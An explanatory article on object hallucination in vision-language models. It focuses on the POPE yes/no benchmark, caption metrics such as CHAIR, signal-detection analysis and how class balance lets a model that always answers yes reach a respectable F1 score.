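# Object hallucination in multimodal language models: yes/no benchmarks and the bias towards answering yes

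## Object hallucination and how yes/no questions test for it

Object hallucination occurs when a vision-language model, a language model that takes images as well as text, states or confirms that an object is in an image when it is not. For example, in *THRONE*, Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) showed a photograph to LLaVA-1.5, an open model that appears in much of the research on the subject, and asked what was happening in it. The model described a man hanging clothes on a line attached to the back of a moving car. When asked whether there was a traffic light in the image, it answered yes and added that the man was near it, although the photograph has no traffic light.

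Such errors matter most when someone acts on the answer without seeing the picture. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of visually impaired people who use automatic captions, some of whom prefer a correct caption to a complete one.

Researchers usually test for object hallucination by asking a model yes/no questions about whether a named object is present, over many images and objects, and comparing each answer with the known one. The answers are easy to score but harder to interpret, because several 2023 models answered yes to nearly every question in POPE, the best-known test of this kind, and a model can do that whether it processes the image well or badly.

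### How a vision-language model arrives at yes or no

Most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, roughly one for each small patch. A connector converts those vectors into the format the language model takes. The language model then processes them together with the words of the question and writes the answer. Jayakumar and Thilak's *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) describes LLaVA-1.5 as having a CLIP network as the encoder, a small two-layer network as the connector, and Vicuna-1.5 with seven billion parameters as the language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three modules with newer components. But some recent systems have no separate encoder, including Gemma 4 12B Unified and Inkling (*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, 2026).

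According to *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023), which introduced POPE, developers typically first train an image encoder on images and a language model on text. They then align the two on captioned images, and finally fine-tune all or part of the combined model on questions and instructions about pictures. The language model therefore learns a great deal about which things are usually found together before it processes any images.

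The answer comes out one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Vision Inference Former* (2026) sets out the usual computation. The language model condenses image and question into an internal state *h*, and the output layer, a matrix *W*, turns that state into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

p(next token) = softmax(W h)

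With a yes/no question the first token nearly always settles the matter. Jayakumar and Thilak logged it for 9,000 questions put to LLaVA-1.5 and found "Yes" 3,893 times, "No" 5,107 times and nothing else. The model was decoding greedily, which means it always emitted the token with the highest score. Since softmax divides by the same total for every token, that total cancels when one compares the two answers:

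log p(yes) − log p(no) = score(yes) − score(no)

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) call this difference the decision margin. The model answers yes when the margin is above zero and no when it is below. Margins of 0.1 and 10 both produce a yes, so a test that records only the answer doesn't show how close the model was to answering no.

### Unprompted mentions and false confirmations

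A model can hallucinate an object by mentioning it unprompted, in a caption or description, or by confirming that it is there when a question names it. Kaul and colleagues call these Type I and Type II hallucinations, and the traffic light is Type II. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) defines false confirmation more narrowly, as answering "Yes" to "Can you see an *object* in this image?" when the object is absent.

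Kaul and colleagues ranked eleven models by their own description benchmark and by POPE, which uses yes/no questions, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.2. The sample included three pairs of a model and its successor, and the successors generally did better on the yes/no questions but slightly worse on the descriptions. The correlation is a rough estimate because there were only eleven models, and all of them date from the early period of the field, but the result is enough to rule out treating a yes/no score as a general measure of hallucination.

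### Scoring captions with CHAIR

The older way to measure object hallucination starts from captions. Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which has a version for objects and a version for sentences:

CHAIRi = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

One of their examples is the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", for a picture without a bench. The caption mentions three objects (person, phone, bench) and one is absent, so CHAIRi is 0.33. CHAIRs is 1 because the only caption contains an error. The captioning systems of 2018 made such an error in 7.4% to 17.7% of captions on the standard test set.

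Both numbers depend on the wording of the request. When Li and colleagues asked the original LLaVA to "Generate a short caption of the image", 10.5% of the objects it mentioned were absent from the image, and 32.7% of its captions contained such an error. When they asked for "a brief description of the given image", those figures rose to 18.8% and 62.7%. The wording also changed how models ranked, as LLaVA had a lower CHAIRi than MultiModal-GPT with the first request but a higher one with the second.

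Caption length explains part of this. Suppose each object mention has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A caption with three mentions then contains an error 27% of the time, and one with ten mentions 65% of the time, although the model is equally reliable per object. In Li and colleagues' tests, InstructBLIP had the lowest CHAIR scores and also by far the shortest captions. Kaul and colleagues note that a system that names one object correctly and otherwise writes "A natural scene" gets a perfect score.

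Parsing is another problem for CHAIR, which finds objects by matching words against a list of 80 categories from COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs. Rohrbach and colleagues needed a synonym list, so that "player" counts as a person, and special rules for compounds, so that "hot dog" does not count as a dog. Such rules leave gaps. For example, Kaul and colleagues found that CHAIR counts "toilet seat" as a chair.

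Better rules would not settle every case, because a caption can name an object without stating that it is there. "A bench for people to sit on" does not mean there are people in the picture. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, collected mentions of this type from five models, and CHAIR counted about half of them as hallucinations. Such mentions have become more common as models have improved, rising from 1.3% of object mentions in LLaVA-1.5 to between 4.2% and 5.0% in four newer models, while the rate of real hallucinations in captions fell from 28.2% to between 5.7% and 8.9%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this means very roughly two or three wrongly counted mentions per hundred, against six genuine hallucinations, which is too much noise for comparing good models.

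Yes/no probing avoids most of these difficulties. The tester chooses the object, the answer has a fixed form, and caption length drops out.

### The four outcomes and the metrics built on them

Each question has a correct answer and a given answer, so there are four possible outcomes. For a positive question (object present), yes is a true positive and no is a false negative. For a negative question (object absent), no is a true negative and yes is a false positive, which is an object hallucination. The table shows hypothetical answers to ten questions about one street scene.

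| Is there a … in the image? | Correct answer | Model's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | yes | yes | true positive |
| person | yes | yes | true positive |
| bus | yes | yes | true positive |
| dog | yes | yes | true positive |
| bicycle | yes | no | false negative |
| traffic light | no | yes | false positive |
| bench | no | yes | false positive |
| boat | no | no | true negative |
| fork | no | no | true negative |
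| zebra | no | no | true negative |

With TP, FP, TN and FN for the four counts (4, 2, 3 and 1), the usual metrics are:

- Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct: (TP + TN) ÷ all questions = 7/10 = 0.70.
- Precision, the share of yes answers that are correct: TP ÷ (TP + FP) = 4/6 = 0.67.
- Recall, the share of positive questions answered yes: TP ÷ (TP + FN) = 4/5 = 0.80.
- True negative rate, the share of negative questions answered no: TN ÷ (TN + FP) = 3/5 = 0.60. One minus this is the false alarm rate, here 0.40.
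- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN) = 8/11 = 0.73.
- Yes-rate, the share of all questions answered yes: (TP + FP) ÷ all questions = 6/10 = 0.60.

POPE's main score is F1, which does not count true negatives. Li and colleagues describe precision and recall roughly as accuracy on the two kinds of question, but precision depends on the answers to both kinds, and accuracy on negative questions is the true negative rate.

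A yes-rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers should have been yes. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) therefore measures yes-bias as the yes-rate minus the true share of positive questions. In the table, that is 0.60 − 0.50, or ten percentage points. This difference equals (FP − FN) ÷ all questions, so a model that makes many errors can still have a yes-bias of zero if it has as many false positives as false negatives.

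Models can also be biased towards answering no. Jayakumar and Thilak counted 1,174 true positives, 182 false positives, 1,318 true negatives and 326 false negatives for a compressed version of LLaVA-1.5 on 3,000 POPE questions. The correct answer was yes for half of the questions, and the other half asked about absent objects chosen to tempt the model into answering yes. Accuracy is 83.1%, precision 86.6%, recall 78.3%, the true negative rate 87.9% and F1 82.2%. The model answered yes to 45.2% of the questions, so it leaned slightly towards no in this set-up.

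### What a wrong yes can reflect

The wrong answer about the traffic light could have come from any of three faults. The model may not have extracted enough from the image to tell that no traffic light was there. It may have extracted enough, but answered yes because a street with a car in it made a traffic light likely. Or it may need very little evidence to answer yes to any question. These faults have different remedies, and a single wrong answer does not show which one caused it.

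A model can hallucinate objects because its image encoder loses visual detail. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) argues that encoders such as CLIP, which are trained to match images to text, keep the general meaning of a scene but discard texture, local geometry and fine spatial structure. The language model cannot recover what the encoder has discarded. But the encoder is not always the cause. *NoLan* (2026) examined LLaVA's encoder on its own and reports that encoders can detect objects accurately while the full model still hallucinates. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025) found units inside several models that are strongly active when a question mentions something absent from the picture, yet the probability of "No" stayed low. In those cases the information had reached the language model but did not determine the answer.

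The oldest explanation for object hallucination is that models infer objects from context. Rohrbach and colleagues examined the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", written for a picture with no fork. A classifier given only the image predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while a language model given only the preceding words ranked "fork" first. Among the systems they tested, those that hallucinated more made errors closer to the language model's predictions. Augustin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the vision-language model PaliGemma, which confirmed a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in pictures of mountainsides that showed none. It also confirmed a leopard in pictures of beads, an association most people would not expect, and they could only suggest that the existence of "leopard beads" had something to do with it.

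Removing the object while leaving its surroundings tests this more directly. Lan and colleagues altered POPE images that contained the object in question. LLaVA-1.5 answered yes for 97% of the originals, for 87% after they blacked out the object's pixels, and for 71% after they blacked out the whole rectangle around it. A blacked-out object keeps its outline, which is visual evidence, so replacing the object with an unrelated one is a better test. When they did this, LLaVA-1.5 still answered yes 63% of the time and the newer Qwen3-VL models between 27% and 35%, where the correct rate is zero. In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) similarly erased objects such as the wheels of a skateboard. Qwen3VL-32B-Instruct, one of the stronger models they tested, got 64.5% of the questions about erased objects right, so expectation remains a problem in models far better than those of 2023.

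The last explanation concerns the decision threshold, the amount of evidence a model needs before it answers yes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers, keeps the threshold apart from the ability to discriminate. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) states the idea simply: an observer reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. From the recall *H* (the "hit rate") and the false alarm rate *F* one computes

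d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The sensitivity d′ measures how well the model separates present from absent objects, and a value of zero means not at all. The criterion c locates the threshold; as *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) puts it, a negative value means a preference for yes. The ten answers in the table give a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about −0.3. Jayakumar and Thilak's counts give about 1.95 and +0.2, which is better discrimination and a more cautious threshold.

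Moving the threshold can change a model's score without changing what it perceives. Suppose the margin for the bench in the table was 0.2 and the margin for every other yes was above 1. Requiring a margin of 0.5 would change the answer for the bench to a correct no and raise accuracy from 70% to 80%. If the margin for the dog had been 0.3, the same rule would also have changed that answer to an incorrect no, and accuracy would have stayed at 70%.

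Two studies removed the image, which might isolate the threshold, but their results do not quite agree. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports a high yes-rate without any image and attributes it to the language model. Lan and colleagues found margins close to zero in that condition, which they interpret as little preference either way. The studies used different models and questions, but their findings may also be compatible, since a margin just above zero on every question produces a yes-rate of 100%.

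The measures d′ and c also do not separate all three explanations. Expectation raises the false alarm rate for absent objects that suit the scene, which in the pooled figures looks like poorer discrimination together with a lower threshold. Errors on individual objects help distinguish the explanations. A low threshold adds yes answers for all objects, including the zebra and the bench, whereas expectation adds them only for objects that suit the scene, such as the bench. Poor perception should also produce misses for objects that are present, such as the bicycle. The fault a benchmark detects therefore depends partly on which absent objects it asks about. POPE chooses these in three ways, ranging from random selection to selecting objects that often appear alongside those in the picture.

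## POPE, and the first models that answered yes to almost everything

Li and colleagues published POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) in 2023, after LLaVA's short captions had unexpectedly mentioned an absent object two and a half times as often as the captions of OSCAR, an older and smaller model. Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was the final fine-tuning on instructions about pictures. Developers had built most of that training data from COCO, so it could have taught models which objects were likely to appear.

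### Which absent objects the models mentioned

A few of COCO's 80 categories account for most of its annotated objects. A model that has absorbed those frequencies should hallucinate common objects more often than rare ones. It should also hallucinate the usual companions of whatever is in the picture, such as a keyboard next to a laptop. Li and colleagues tested the first prediction with a hit ratio:

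HR_A@k = (1/n) × Σ [Hit@k(i) ÷ Hallucinated(i)]

The sum runs over n images. Hallucinated(i) is the number of absent objects that the model mentions for image i, and Hit@k(i) is how many of those are among the k most frequent objects in COCO. If a caption mentions four absent objects and two are in the top ten, the image contributes 0.5 to the sum. The measure for the second prediction, HR_C@k(o), replaces the frequency list with the k objects that most often appear in the same image as a given object o. The table gives both ratios, the second for dining tables.

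| Model | HR_A@10 | HR_A@20 | HR_A@30 | HR_C@10 | HR_C@20 | HR_C@30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| LLaVA | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

About half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most frequent of the 80 categories. In pictures with a dining table, more than half were among the ten objects that most often appear with one. The proportion was similar for pictures with chairs (0.52 to 0.59) and somewhat higher for pictures with cars (0.60 to 0.76).

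The cause of this pattern is less clear than the pattern itself. Objects that are common in COCO are mostly common elsewhere too, so the models could have learned to expect them from ordinary text or from the captions used earlier in training, rather than from the instruction data. Training a model on rebalanced instructions would have separated these possibilities, but Li and colleagues did not do this. The two ratios also overlap, because a very frequent object often appears with almost every other object.

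### Building the questions for one image

POPE turns these findings into a test. Li and colleagues randomly selected 500 images from COCO's validation set, each with more than three annotated objects, and wrote six questions per image. One image contains a person, skis and a snowboard, and its three positive questions are about those objects. All three use the template "Is there a … in the image?", so one of them reads "Is there a skis in the image?"

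The three negative questions need absent objects, and POPE has three versions that differ in how they choose them:

| Version | Rule for choosing absent objects | Objects for this image |
|---|---|---|
| Random | any three categories not in the image | car, sandwich, couch |
| Popular | the three most frequent categories not in the image | dining table, car, chair |
| Adversarial | the three categories that most often accompany the objects in the image, but are not in it | backpack, car, dog |

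Each version therefore has 1,500 positive and 1,500 negative questions. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) points out that the positive questions are the same in all three versions, so the usual total of 9,000 questions contains only 1,500 different positive ones. Any real difference between a model's scores on the three versions has to come from the questions about absent objects.

One small exception is that the adversarial question set misspells "image" as "imange" in some questions that use "an", such as the one about an umbrella. This may be why Jayakumar and Thilak counted 1,191 correct yes answers from LLaVA-1.5 on the random and popular versions but 1,174 on the adversarial one. They used greedy decoding, so the difference did not come from random sampling.

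The popular and adversarial versions choose objects by crude rules. The popular version uses one frequency ranking for every image, so its questions are often about dining tables, cars and chairs. The adversarial version ranks objects by the raw number of times they appear with those in the image, which favours common objects whether or not they suit the scene. For a picture with a person, a bicycle and a car, the questions are about a motorcycle and a truck, but also a dining table, presumably because people and dining tables appear together in so many pictures.

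### What the five models answered

Li and colleagues gave these questions to five models that were new at the time. The table shows their results in percent. They did not report the true negative rate, but it equals twice the accuracy minus the recall because half of the questions are positive.

| Model | Version | Accuracy | Recall | True negative rate | F1 | Yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
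| MultiModal-GPT | random | 50.0 | 100.0 | 0.1 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| | popular | 50.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| | adversarial | 50.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl | random | 53.3 | 99.5 | 7.1 | 68.1 | 96.2 |
| | popular | 50.6 | 99.3 | 2.0 | 66.8 | 98.6 |
| | adversarial | 50.7 | 99.3 | 2.0 | 66.8 | 98.7 |
| LLaVA | random | 54.4 | 99.8 | 9.1 | 68.7 | 95.4 |
| | popular | 52.4 | 99.8 | 5.1 | 67.7 | 97.4 |
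| | adversarial | 50.8 | 99.9 | 1.7 | 67.0 | 99.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | random | 77.8 | 82.7 | 73.0 | 78.9 | 54.8 |
| | popular | 68.3 | 82.4 | 54.2 | 72.2 | 64.1 |
| | adversarial | 66.6 | 83.3 | 49.9 | 71.4 | 66.7 |
| InstructBLIP | random | 88.7 | 93.9 | 83.5 | 89.3 | 55.2 |
| | popular | 81.4 | 93.9 | 68.8 | 83.4 | 62.6 |
| | adversarial | 74.4 | 93.3 | 55.4 | 78.5 | 69.0 |

MultiModal-GPT answered no once in 9,000 questions. LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl had yes-rates between 95% and 99%. Li and colleagues called these three models "over confident" and took their F1 scores, all below 70, as a sign of severe hallucination, although a model that always answers yes would score 66.7.

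LLaVA rarely answered no, but when it did, it was nearly always right. On the random version it answered no 139 times, and the object was absent in 136 of those cases. It evidently had some information about which objects were missing, but answered no only when it had extremely little evidence that the object was present. In signal detection terms, d′ (the ability to tell present from absent objects) was about 1.54 for LLaVA and 1.55 for MiniGPT-4 on this version, while the criterion (the decision threshold) was −2.1 for LLaVA and −0.2 for MiniGPT-4. By these measures the two models discriminated equally well, and the 23-point gap in accuracy came from the difference in threshold. The estimate for LLaVA is fragile because it depends on only three missed objects. Ten misses would have lowered its d′ to about 1.1.

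Although LLaVA answered yes to nearly everything in POPE, it did better than MiniGPT-4 on open-ended questions about images in the same paper. LLaVA scored 50.5 to MiniGPT-4's 38.7 on A-OKVQA and 47.6 to 42.2 on GQA, both question-answering datasets. Li and colleagues suggest that MiniGPT-4 did worse because its instruction data came only from captions, whereas LLaVA's included complex questions.

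### Whether the yes answers were real

A scoring error can produce a very high yes-rate. Li and colleagues matched the answers against "yes" and "no", and warned that models sometimes produce neither word. How those answers are scored depends on the script. *eval pope*, a copy of the script for LLaVA, keeps only the first sentence of an answer. It records a no if that sentence contains "no", "No" or "not", and a yes otherwise, so an empty or irrelevant answer counts as a yes.

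Jayakumar and Thilak ran into two errors of this kind. Their text search picked up a word from the wrong part of InstructBLIP's output, which gave it the same F1 as a model that always answers yes on all three versions of POPE. When they compared the model's scores for its first token instead, F1 was between 82 and 88. With LLaVA-1.5, they compared the scores of the lower-case tokens "yes" and "no", which the model never produces at the start of an answer. The measured yes-rate on the adversarial version rose from 45% to 76% and F1 fell from 82.2 to 76.1, although the model's answers had not changed.

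mPLUG-Owl, at least, does seem to have answered yes to almost everything. Pham and Schott (2024), in *H-POPE*, tested it again with different images, and it answered yes to 92% to 93% of questions about objects. It failed to give a clear yes or no to only 417 of about 92,000 questions, far too few to matter. They did not test MultiModal-GPT or the original LLaVA.

When asked about the colour, material and shape of objects, mPLUG-Owl answered yes only 38% to 45% of the time. Its accuracy on these questions was poor (57% to 66%), but the low rate of yes answers rules out the simplest explanation for the collapse, that the model answers yes to any question.

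Pham and Schott suspect the language model is the cause. mPLUG-Owl used LLaMA, which had no training on conversations, while the better models in their test used Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained on them. This fits the components listed by Li and colleagues, where the three collapsed models had LLaMA and the other two had Vicuna. But the collapsed models also had a smaller image encoder than the other two, which could explain the difference instead. The results for LLaVA-1.5 give some support to the language model explanation, because it combines the smaller type of encoder with Vicuna and did not collapse in either later test. However, its training data had also changed, and that could be why it did not collapse.

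### Why scores fall from random to adversarial

In the 2023 results, InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 88.7% on the random version to 74.4% on the adversarial one. Recall barely moved, as expected, since both versions ask the same questions about objects that are present. The fall came from questions about absent objects, where the share the model correctly answered "no" dropped from 83.5% to 55.4%.

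A low threshold for answering yes cannot alone explain a difference between the versions. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to object frequency and co-occurrence, in line with their caption results. Only two models had true negative rates high enough to fall much. MiniGPT-4's rate dropped by 19 points from random to popular and by only four more from popular to adversarial, so for this model, an absent object only had to be common to make a false yes more likely. InstructBLIP's rate dropped by 15 points at the first step and 13 at the second.

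Some of the adversarial errors may have causes other than expectation. Objects that appear together also tend to look alike, so a model may mistake a car for a truck. Some of the "absent" objects are actually in the picture, because the annotators missed them. *What Makes "Good" Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?* (2025) separates expectation from visual similarity. Its benchmark, HOPE, scores each absent category once for co-occurrence with the objects in the image and once for visual similarity to them.

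The choice of absent objects also changes the measured yes-bias. InstructBLIP answered yes to 55% of the questions on the random version, 63% on the popular and 69% on the adversarial, when the correct rate was 50%. A measured yes-bias therefore depends on the questions as well as the model. LLaVA-1.5 answered yes to 58% to 68% of Pham and Schott's object questions, but to 41% to 45% of the questions in Jayakumar and Thilak's run of POPE, which used different images, objects and prompts.

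### Checking the answers against captions

Li and colleagues saw that a yes-or-no answer might not reflect what a model perceives, so they compared the answers with the model's own captions. They used InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 because of their "relatively balanced yes/no distributions".

InstructBLIP answered no for 1,303 objects, and none of them appeared in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered no for 1,445 objects, and five of them appeared in its captions. InstructBLIP answered yes for all 664 objects that its captions mentioned, and MiniGPT-4 did so for 961 out of 1,034, or 93%. Li and colleagues concluded that the answers were reliable.

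This supports the "no" answers of these two models, but it could not have exposed a bias towards "yes". A model that always answers "yes" passes the check, because it confirms every object in its captions and never gives a "no" that could conflict with them. The check does not count the doubtful cases, which are objects that a model confirms when asked but leaves out of its caption. Counting them would be difficult, because short captions leave out many objects that are in the image. Agreement with a caption also does not prove that an answer is accurate, since a model can hallucinate the same object in both its caption and its answer. The check did not include the three models whose answers most needed checking.

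### Images without annotations

POPE requires a list of the objects in each picture, which at first limited it to annotated collections. Li and colleagues removed this limit with SEEM, a tool that automatically outlines and names the objects in an image. They used its labels in place of human ones for images from COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA, and tested three models.

When SEEM's labels replaced human annotations, the ranking stayed mostly the same, with InstructBLIP ahead of MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, and LLaVA still answered yes at least 99% of the time. But the scores changed a good deal. On the adversarial version for COCO, MiniGPT-4's F1 fell from 71.4 to 62.7. Its yes-rate fell from 67% to 52%, while InstructBLIP's rose from 69% to 84%. Li and colleagues attribute the lower scores to SEEM's finer labels, which make the questions harder. They list the mismatch between the tool's labels and human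 annotations among the limits of their method.

The POPE evaluations on A-OKVQA and GQA also included BLIP, a smaller model fine-tuned on questions about images. On the adversarial version for A-OKVQA, BLIP was 82.4% accurate and answered yes to 57% of the questions. InstructBLIP was 65.5% accurate and answered yes to 82%, although it had been trained on that dataset. So existing technology could answer such questions fairly well, and the problem was how developers had assembled and trained the new conversational models.

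Li and colleagues name other limits. They tested few models, none of them closed, and lacked the computing power to use more than part of each dataset. POPE tests only whether models recognize which objects are present, so a higher score does not imply a better model overall.

### POPE since 2023

The models that answered yes to almost everything date from 2023. Neuhaus and Hein tested 17 open models from later families and found average yes-rates between 40% and 58%. Twelve of the 17 were below 50%, though some of their no answers were correct where POPE's labels were wrong. The random version of POPE has become too easy for such models. For example, PaliGemma2-3B wrongly answered yes for only ten of the 1,500 absent objects in that version.

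Later models no longer answer yes to almost everything, but their results still differ between the versions of POPE. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports how much a change to a model's internal computation lowered its hallucination rate. Its figures imply that InternVL3-8B's rate was originally about 4% on the random version, 9% on the popular and 16% on the adversarial. In *Mask What Matters*, Chen, Liu and Qiu (2026) measured LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the same three versions as 84.7%, 80.8% and 77.4% before applying their correction.

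POPE was still in regular use in 2026, mostly for testing such corrections, as in *Beyond Logits* (November 2026). *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning* (2026) used it as a side check and found that fine-tuning on causal reasoning had not made object hallucination significantly worse. Some of the early models were also still in use. *Beyond Global Editing* (2026) tested its method on MiniGPT-4, using both POPE and an "offline" variant that checks captions for absent objects.

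The name POPE no longer refers to a single set of questions. *ESC* (2026) used the original 9,000. Chen and colleagues used 27,000 from COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA, and replaced the COCO labels with Neuhaus and Hein's corrected ones. Two POPE scores for the same model can therefore differ because of the images, the labels or the way a script reads the answers, even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

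## How class balance lets a constant yes score well

The three models that answered yes to almost every POPE question had F1 scores at or barely above 66.7, the score for always answering yes. Always answering yes scores this high because Li and colleagues made yes the correct answer to half of the questions and treated yes as the positive class when calculating F1.

### The score of a constant yes

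Suppose that a share π of the questions is positive and that a model answers yes to all of them. As shares of all questions, TP = π and FP = 1 − π, while FN and TN are both zero. Therefore:

- accuracy = TP + TN = π
- precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP) = π
- recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN) = 1
- F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN) = 2π ÷ (1 + π)

| Share of positive questions (π) | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
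| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The model answers yes to every question in every row. If nine out of ten questions are about objects that are present, it gets an F1 of 95 without processing any images.

Asking mostly about absent objects creates the opposite problem, because a model that always answers no has high accuracy. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* describes a well-known collection of bird photographs with 312 yes/no attributes per image. Most of the attributes are absent, so a constant no would have scored well, and the researchers turned them into questions such as "what colour is the wing?" instead.

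### Guessing without the image

A model that ignores the image need not always give the same answer. Let it answer yes with probability p, whatever the question. On average TP = πp, FP = (1 − π)p, FN = π(1 − p) and TN = (1 − π)(1 − p), which gives:

accuracy = (1 − p) + π(2p − 1)

F1 = 2πp ÷ (πp + (1 − π)p + π) = 2πp ÷ (π + p)

Accuracy depends on π unless p is exactly one half, a result that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Generating Visual Hallucination Test Cases for Multimodal Large Language Models*, state as a theorem. They warn that a test with mostly positive questions would make a model that leans towards yes look reliable. On a balanced test (π = ½) the accuracy of a blind guesser is always 50%, but its F1 still depends on how often it answers yes:

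| Chance of answering yes (p) | Accuracy | F1, yes as positive class | F1, no as positive class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 66.7 |
| 0.25 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| 0.50 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.75 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 0.0 |

Switching from coin tosses to always answering yes raises a guesser's F1 by almost 17 points without any knowledge of the images. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that always answering yes raises a guesser's expected F1 at any class balance. For *a* positive examples, *c* positive answers and a base rate *b*, they give the expected F1 of an uninformative classifier as 2cb ÷ (a + c). Dividing the top and bottom by the number of examples gives the formula above. Its slope in p is 2π² ÷ (π + p)², which is always positive, so each additional yes raises the expected score.

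F1 also rewards extra yes answers from models that do use the image. Suppose a model's probabilities are calibrated, so that objects to which it assigns 40% are present 40% of the time. To maximise accuracy, it should answer yes whenever the probability is above 50%. To maximise F1, it should answer yes whenever the probability is above half of the highest F1 it can reach. That threshold is 40% for a model that can reach 0.80, and 33% for one that can do no better than a constant yes on a balanced test. Tuning a model for F1 will therefore make it confirm some objects that it rates as more likely absent than present, and the threshold is lowest for the models that are worst at telling present objects from absent ones.

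F1 can also hide large differences in hallucination. On a balanced test, a model that never confirms an absent object but recognizes only half of the present ones has a precision of 100%, a recall of 50% and an F1 of 66.7. The constant yes has the same F1, although it confirms every absent object.

A constant yes still scores well after correcting for class balance. *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) gives a version of F1 that does not depend on π, namely 2H ÷ (H + F + 1), where H is the recall and F the false alarm rate. A constant yes has H = 1 and F = 1, so it scores 66.7 on every test.

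### Counting no as the positive class

In the last column of the table, no is the positive class. The F1 of a blind guesser is then 2(1 − π)(1 − p) ÷ (2 − π − p), which falls as p rises. Lipton and colleagues consider this asymmetry a problem wherever both kinds of error are serious, and give the example of classifying tumours as benign or malignant.

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 1,004 images with questions about the existence, attributes and relations of objects, and it treats no as the positive class. On the existence questions, LLaVA had an F1 of 8.4 and mPLUG-Owl one of 17.2, whereas both had scored between 66 and 69 on POPE. The two benchmarks use different images and questions, but the F1 for LLaVA's answers to the random version of POPE also falls, from 68.7 to 16.6, when the positive class is changed from yes to no.

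This choice instead favours a model that always answers no. AMBER's existence questions ask about objects that are absent but plausible for the scene, so a constant no would get nearly all of them right. To guard against this, Wang and colleagues calculated accuracy over all questions, but this works only in part. Their figures for accuracy, precision and recall imply that no is the correct answer to about two thirds of AMBER's questions. A constant no would therefore have an accuracy of about 66% and an F1 of about 80. Only three of the nine models they tested had a higher F1 (InstructBLIP, Qwen-VL and GPT-4V), and three had a lower accuracy.

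### LLaVA's answers as counts

The counts are easy to recover from the percentages Li and colleagues published. The random version has 1,500 questions whose correct answer is yes and 1,500 whose correct answer is no. LLaVA's recall of 99.80% means 1,497 true positives and three false negatives. Its accuracy of 54.43% means 1,633 correct answers, so 136 of them are true negatives, which leaves 1,364 false positives.

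| | Answered yes | Answered no |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | 1,497 | 3 |
| Object absent | 1,364 | 136 |

F1 is 2,994 ÷ (2,994 + 1,364 + 3), or 68.65%, which matches the published figure and is two points above a constant yes.

*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* rescales some of its scores by subtracting the score of a rule that ignores the image, then dividing by the difference between that baseline and a perfect score. The same calculation on POPE F1 scores, with a baseline of 66.7, gives LLaVA 6%, MiniGPT-4 37% and InstructBLIP 68%. The published scores of 68.7, 78.9 and 89.3 make the three models look much closer together.

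Class balance also affects the distance between two real models. If a model's recall H and false alarm rate F stay fixed while the mix of questions changes,

F1 = 2πH ÷ (πH + π + (1 − π)F)

With 90% positive questions, LLaVA would have an F1 score of 95.1 and InstructBLIP 96.0. With 10% positive questions, they would score 19.6 and 54.9. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) shows how to convert precision and F-scores to a fixed class ratio. Without this conversion, F1 scores from tests with different class balance are not comparable, even for the same model.

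### POPE's test of prompt stability

One of Li and colleagues' arguments for POPE was that its scores depend less on the wording of the request than caption scores do. They tested LLaVA with four wordings of the POPE question and four requests for a caption. The POPE F1 scores averaged 67.43, with a standard deviation of 0.78. For the captions, CHAIRi, the share of mentioned objects that were absent, averaged 13.88, with a standard deviation of 3.22.

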